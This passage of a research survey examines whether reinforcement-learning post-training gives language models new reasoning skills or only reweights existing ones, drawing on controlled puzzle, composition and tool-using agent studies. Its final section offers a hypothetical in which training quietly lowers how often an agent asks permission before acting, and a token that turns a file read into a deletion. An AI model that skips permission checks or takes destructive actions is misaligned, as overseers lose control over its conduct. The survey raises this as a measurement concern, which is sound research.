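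On the harder AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from power sampling. For two base models on two years of problems, it stayed about 5 to 14 points below the trained models. The share of answers without a final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition is a risk with power sampling because repeated text can be very probable under a language model even when it is useless.

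This failure shows that the base model's probabilities are a poor guide to which answers are right on hard problems. During RLVR, the checking program supplies that information, but power sampling has no checker. The failure doesn't show that the base model lacked the solutions, because with 256 attempts the 4B base model solved as many AIME problems as its trained version.

Later samplers search more selectively. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) restarts the text at high-entropy positions instead of random ones and reports better results. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also rewrites mostly at uncertain positions. It describes another method, by other researchers, that approximates the power distribution token by token without the accept-or-reject procedure. The limits that Zhang and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to the sampler.

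### Skills that the base model never shows

The strongest evidence against the reweighting view comes from artificial tasks, where researchers can control what the model knew beforehand. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a programming notation for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in that form. One family of puzzles, with 742 training and 100 test problems, requires programs that accept tapes containing a given color pattern and reject all others.

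Sun and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. If that means 12,800 attempts in total, its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. Ordinary GRPO also failed, as expected when every answer earns zero reward. They then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. This helped a little, but progress soon stalled with almost no complete solutions.

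From that point, the researchers again rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model solved less than 1% of the problems. Then its success rate rose abruptly and ended near 100%. The base model gave these programs a positive probability, but it does that for every text. Measured against any budget the researchers tried, training produced new solutions and a new ability to solve these problems reliably.

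Sun and colleagues don't know everything in the model's pretraining data, so they can't rule out that it had already learned related ideas. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* removes this doubt by pretraining a model only on chains of symbol replacements, such as exchanging one letter for a short string. After reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer alone, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers helped early on, but the gains then leveled off. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), which uses the same kind of task, explains that the pretraining chains apply valid replacements at random. The model had therefore seen every individual step, but no demonstrations of how to choose steps to reach a goal.

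In these cases, the new part is the combination. Yuan, Chen and colleagues make the same case directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model two functions separately and withheld examples that apply one to the result of the other. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings.

### When combination succeeds

Qu tested how rare a success can be before this stops working. The problems apply operations to a five-digit string. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and another adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in turn to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly but saw no problems that mixed them. Some copies of the models then trained on 100 or 300 mixed examples, and all copies, including those that saw none, went through the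 same GRPO training. The table shows pass@64 on new mixed problems before and after GRPO.

| Model | No mixed examples | 100 mixed examples | 300 mixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 0.18 → 0.48 | 0.89 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 0.07 → 0.32 | 0.53 → 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 0.50 | 0.63 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 1.00 |

Knowing both operations was not enough for the two Qwen models. Gemma also started with a pass@64 of zero on the test problems, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for GRPO to learn from. A pass@64 of zero on a test set therefore doesn't prove that training has nothing to amplify.

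The Gemma test problems went from no observed solutions to half of them solved, so the claim that training adds no new solutions is false at a budget of 64 attempts. The result can still be called reweighting, since training started from successes that already occurred. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how much the starting point matters on longer chains of four string operations. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised practice on combined operations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half as many training tokens.

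*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise finds that reinforcement learning builds new composite skills only if the model already has the component skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, while practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

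New combinations of skills can extend beyond the training problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented Countdown solutions as trees showing which calculations feed into which. After training, models solved problems with more numbers than the training problems had, and used tree shapes they had not seen in training. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained weak on some deep ones. These results are compatible with the loss of coverage that Zhou and Li found on the same puzzle, because a model can gain new kinds of solution on large problems while losing alternatives on small ones.

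### Where no new strategy appears

Other controlled experiments support the reweighting view. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and tested them on problems that required both together. The models improved strongly on the separate skills, but the gains seldom carried over to the combined problems. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem needed a different kind of solution. Sun and colleagues also found that their models could handle harder and recombined problems but mostly failed when a problem needed an unconventional approach.

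In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) looked at strategies more closely, using arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of steps, which suits working forward. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which suits working backward. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture. All three versions scored about 80% on short problems.

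During GRPO training on longer problems, the forward-only model leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the mixed model exceeded 95%. The mixed model had learned which strategy to use for each problem. The other two got better at the strategy each already knew but never discovered the other one. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning selects among existing strategies, though the experiment used a small model and a fairly strong KL penalty of 0.05.

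Krishnamurthy and colleagues classify longer chains of known steps as an improved strategy, whereas Yuan and colleagues call a learned combination a new skill, so they disagree partly about what counts as "new". The experimental results are more consistent than these labels. Training can combine known steps into solutions that sampling would almost never find, but there is little evidence that it invents entirely new steps or approaches.

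Cui and colleagues attribute the ceiling on accuracy to lost entropy, not to reinforcement learning itself. Lost entropy would also hinder combination, because a policy that no longer samples alternatives can't find a rare success by chance. But the higher accuracy of their entropy-preserving runs doesn't by itself show that the model found new solutions. Preserving entropy also can't be sufficient, because ordinary GRPO failed on the Manufactoria problems from the first step, before it could have lost any entropy.

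### Agents that use tools

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that write one answer without interruption. An agent instead writes a command, reads what a search engine or program returns, and continues, so part of its context comes from outside the model.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with GRPO to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. The hardest questions need two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts and up to five searches per attempt, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions, and the starting model solved 77. With one attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse than the starting model, 33.5% against 36.3%. Results in mathematics usually go the other way, with the trained model ahead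 on one attempt and behind on many.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent can do, but the evidence is weak. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference from supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training questions is stronger. The GRPO agent solved nine questions that the fine-tuned agent missed, while the fine-tuned agent solved only one that the GRPO agent missed.

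The study also measured how improbable the trained agent's successful text was under the starting model. Search queries averaged 0.73 nats per token and reasoning averaged 1.12, which Zhai and colleagues take as a sign that training mostly changed how the agent uses what it finds. But reasoning may be less predictable than search queries anyway, and the comparison doesn't include the same figures for the starting model's own text. When they combined one model's searches with the other's reasoning, the differences were under two points and within the noise. They describe the mechanism as reweighting but also say the agent gained new capabilities. Both can be true only if reweighting tokens and strategies can produce new solutions.

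Entropy also behaves differently in agents. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that token entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, and rises more after search results than after Python output. Its training method explores more at those points. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), the pattern depended on the software that connects the model to its tools. With the same model and benchmark, entropy fell as tool calls accumulated in one system, but in another it peaked around the fourth call in wrong attempts. Low entropy sometimes accompanied wrong answers. An entropy cutoff chosen on mathematics answers may therefore select quite different decisions in an agent.

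None of these agent studies compares the full next-token distributions at every position before and after training, or swaps single tokens between the original and trained models. It is still unknown whether the changes are as sparse in agent tasks as in mathematics.

### Small changes in tokens, large changes in conduct

Changing only a few tokens can still change a model's behavior substantially, because divergence doesn't measure what effect a token has. In an agent, one token can decide whether a command reads a file or deletes it, and every later step depends on the result.

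A small shift in probability can also have a large effect when it is repeated. Suppose an agent has 20 occasions during a task to ask permission before acting. It asks with probability 0.99 each time before training and 0.90 afterward. The Jensen–Shannon divergence at each of these positions is about 0.02, well below the threshold of 0.1 in *Sparse but Critical*, and asking is still the most likely choice. A token-by-token comparison would therefore count no divergent tokens and no changed first choices, but the chance that the agent asks on all 20 occasions falls from 82% to 12%.
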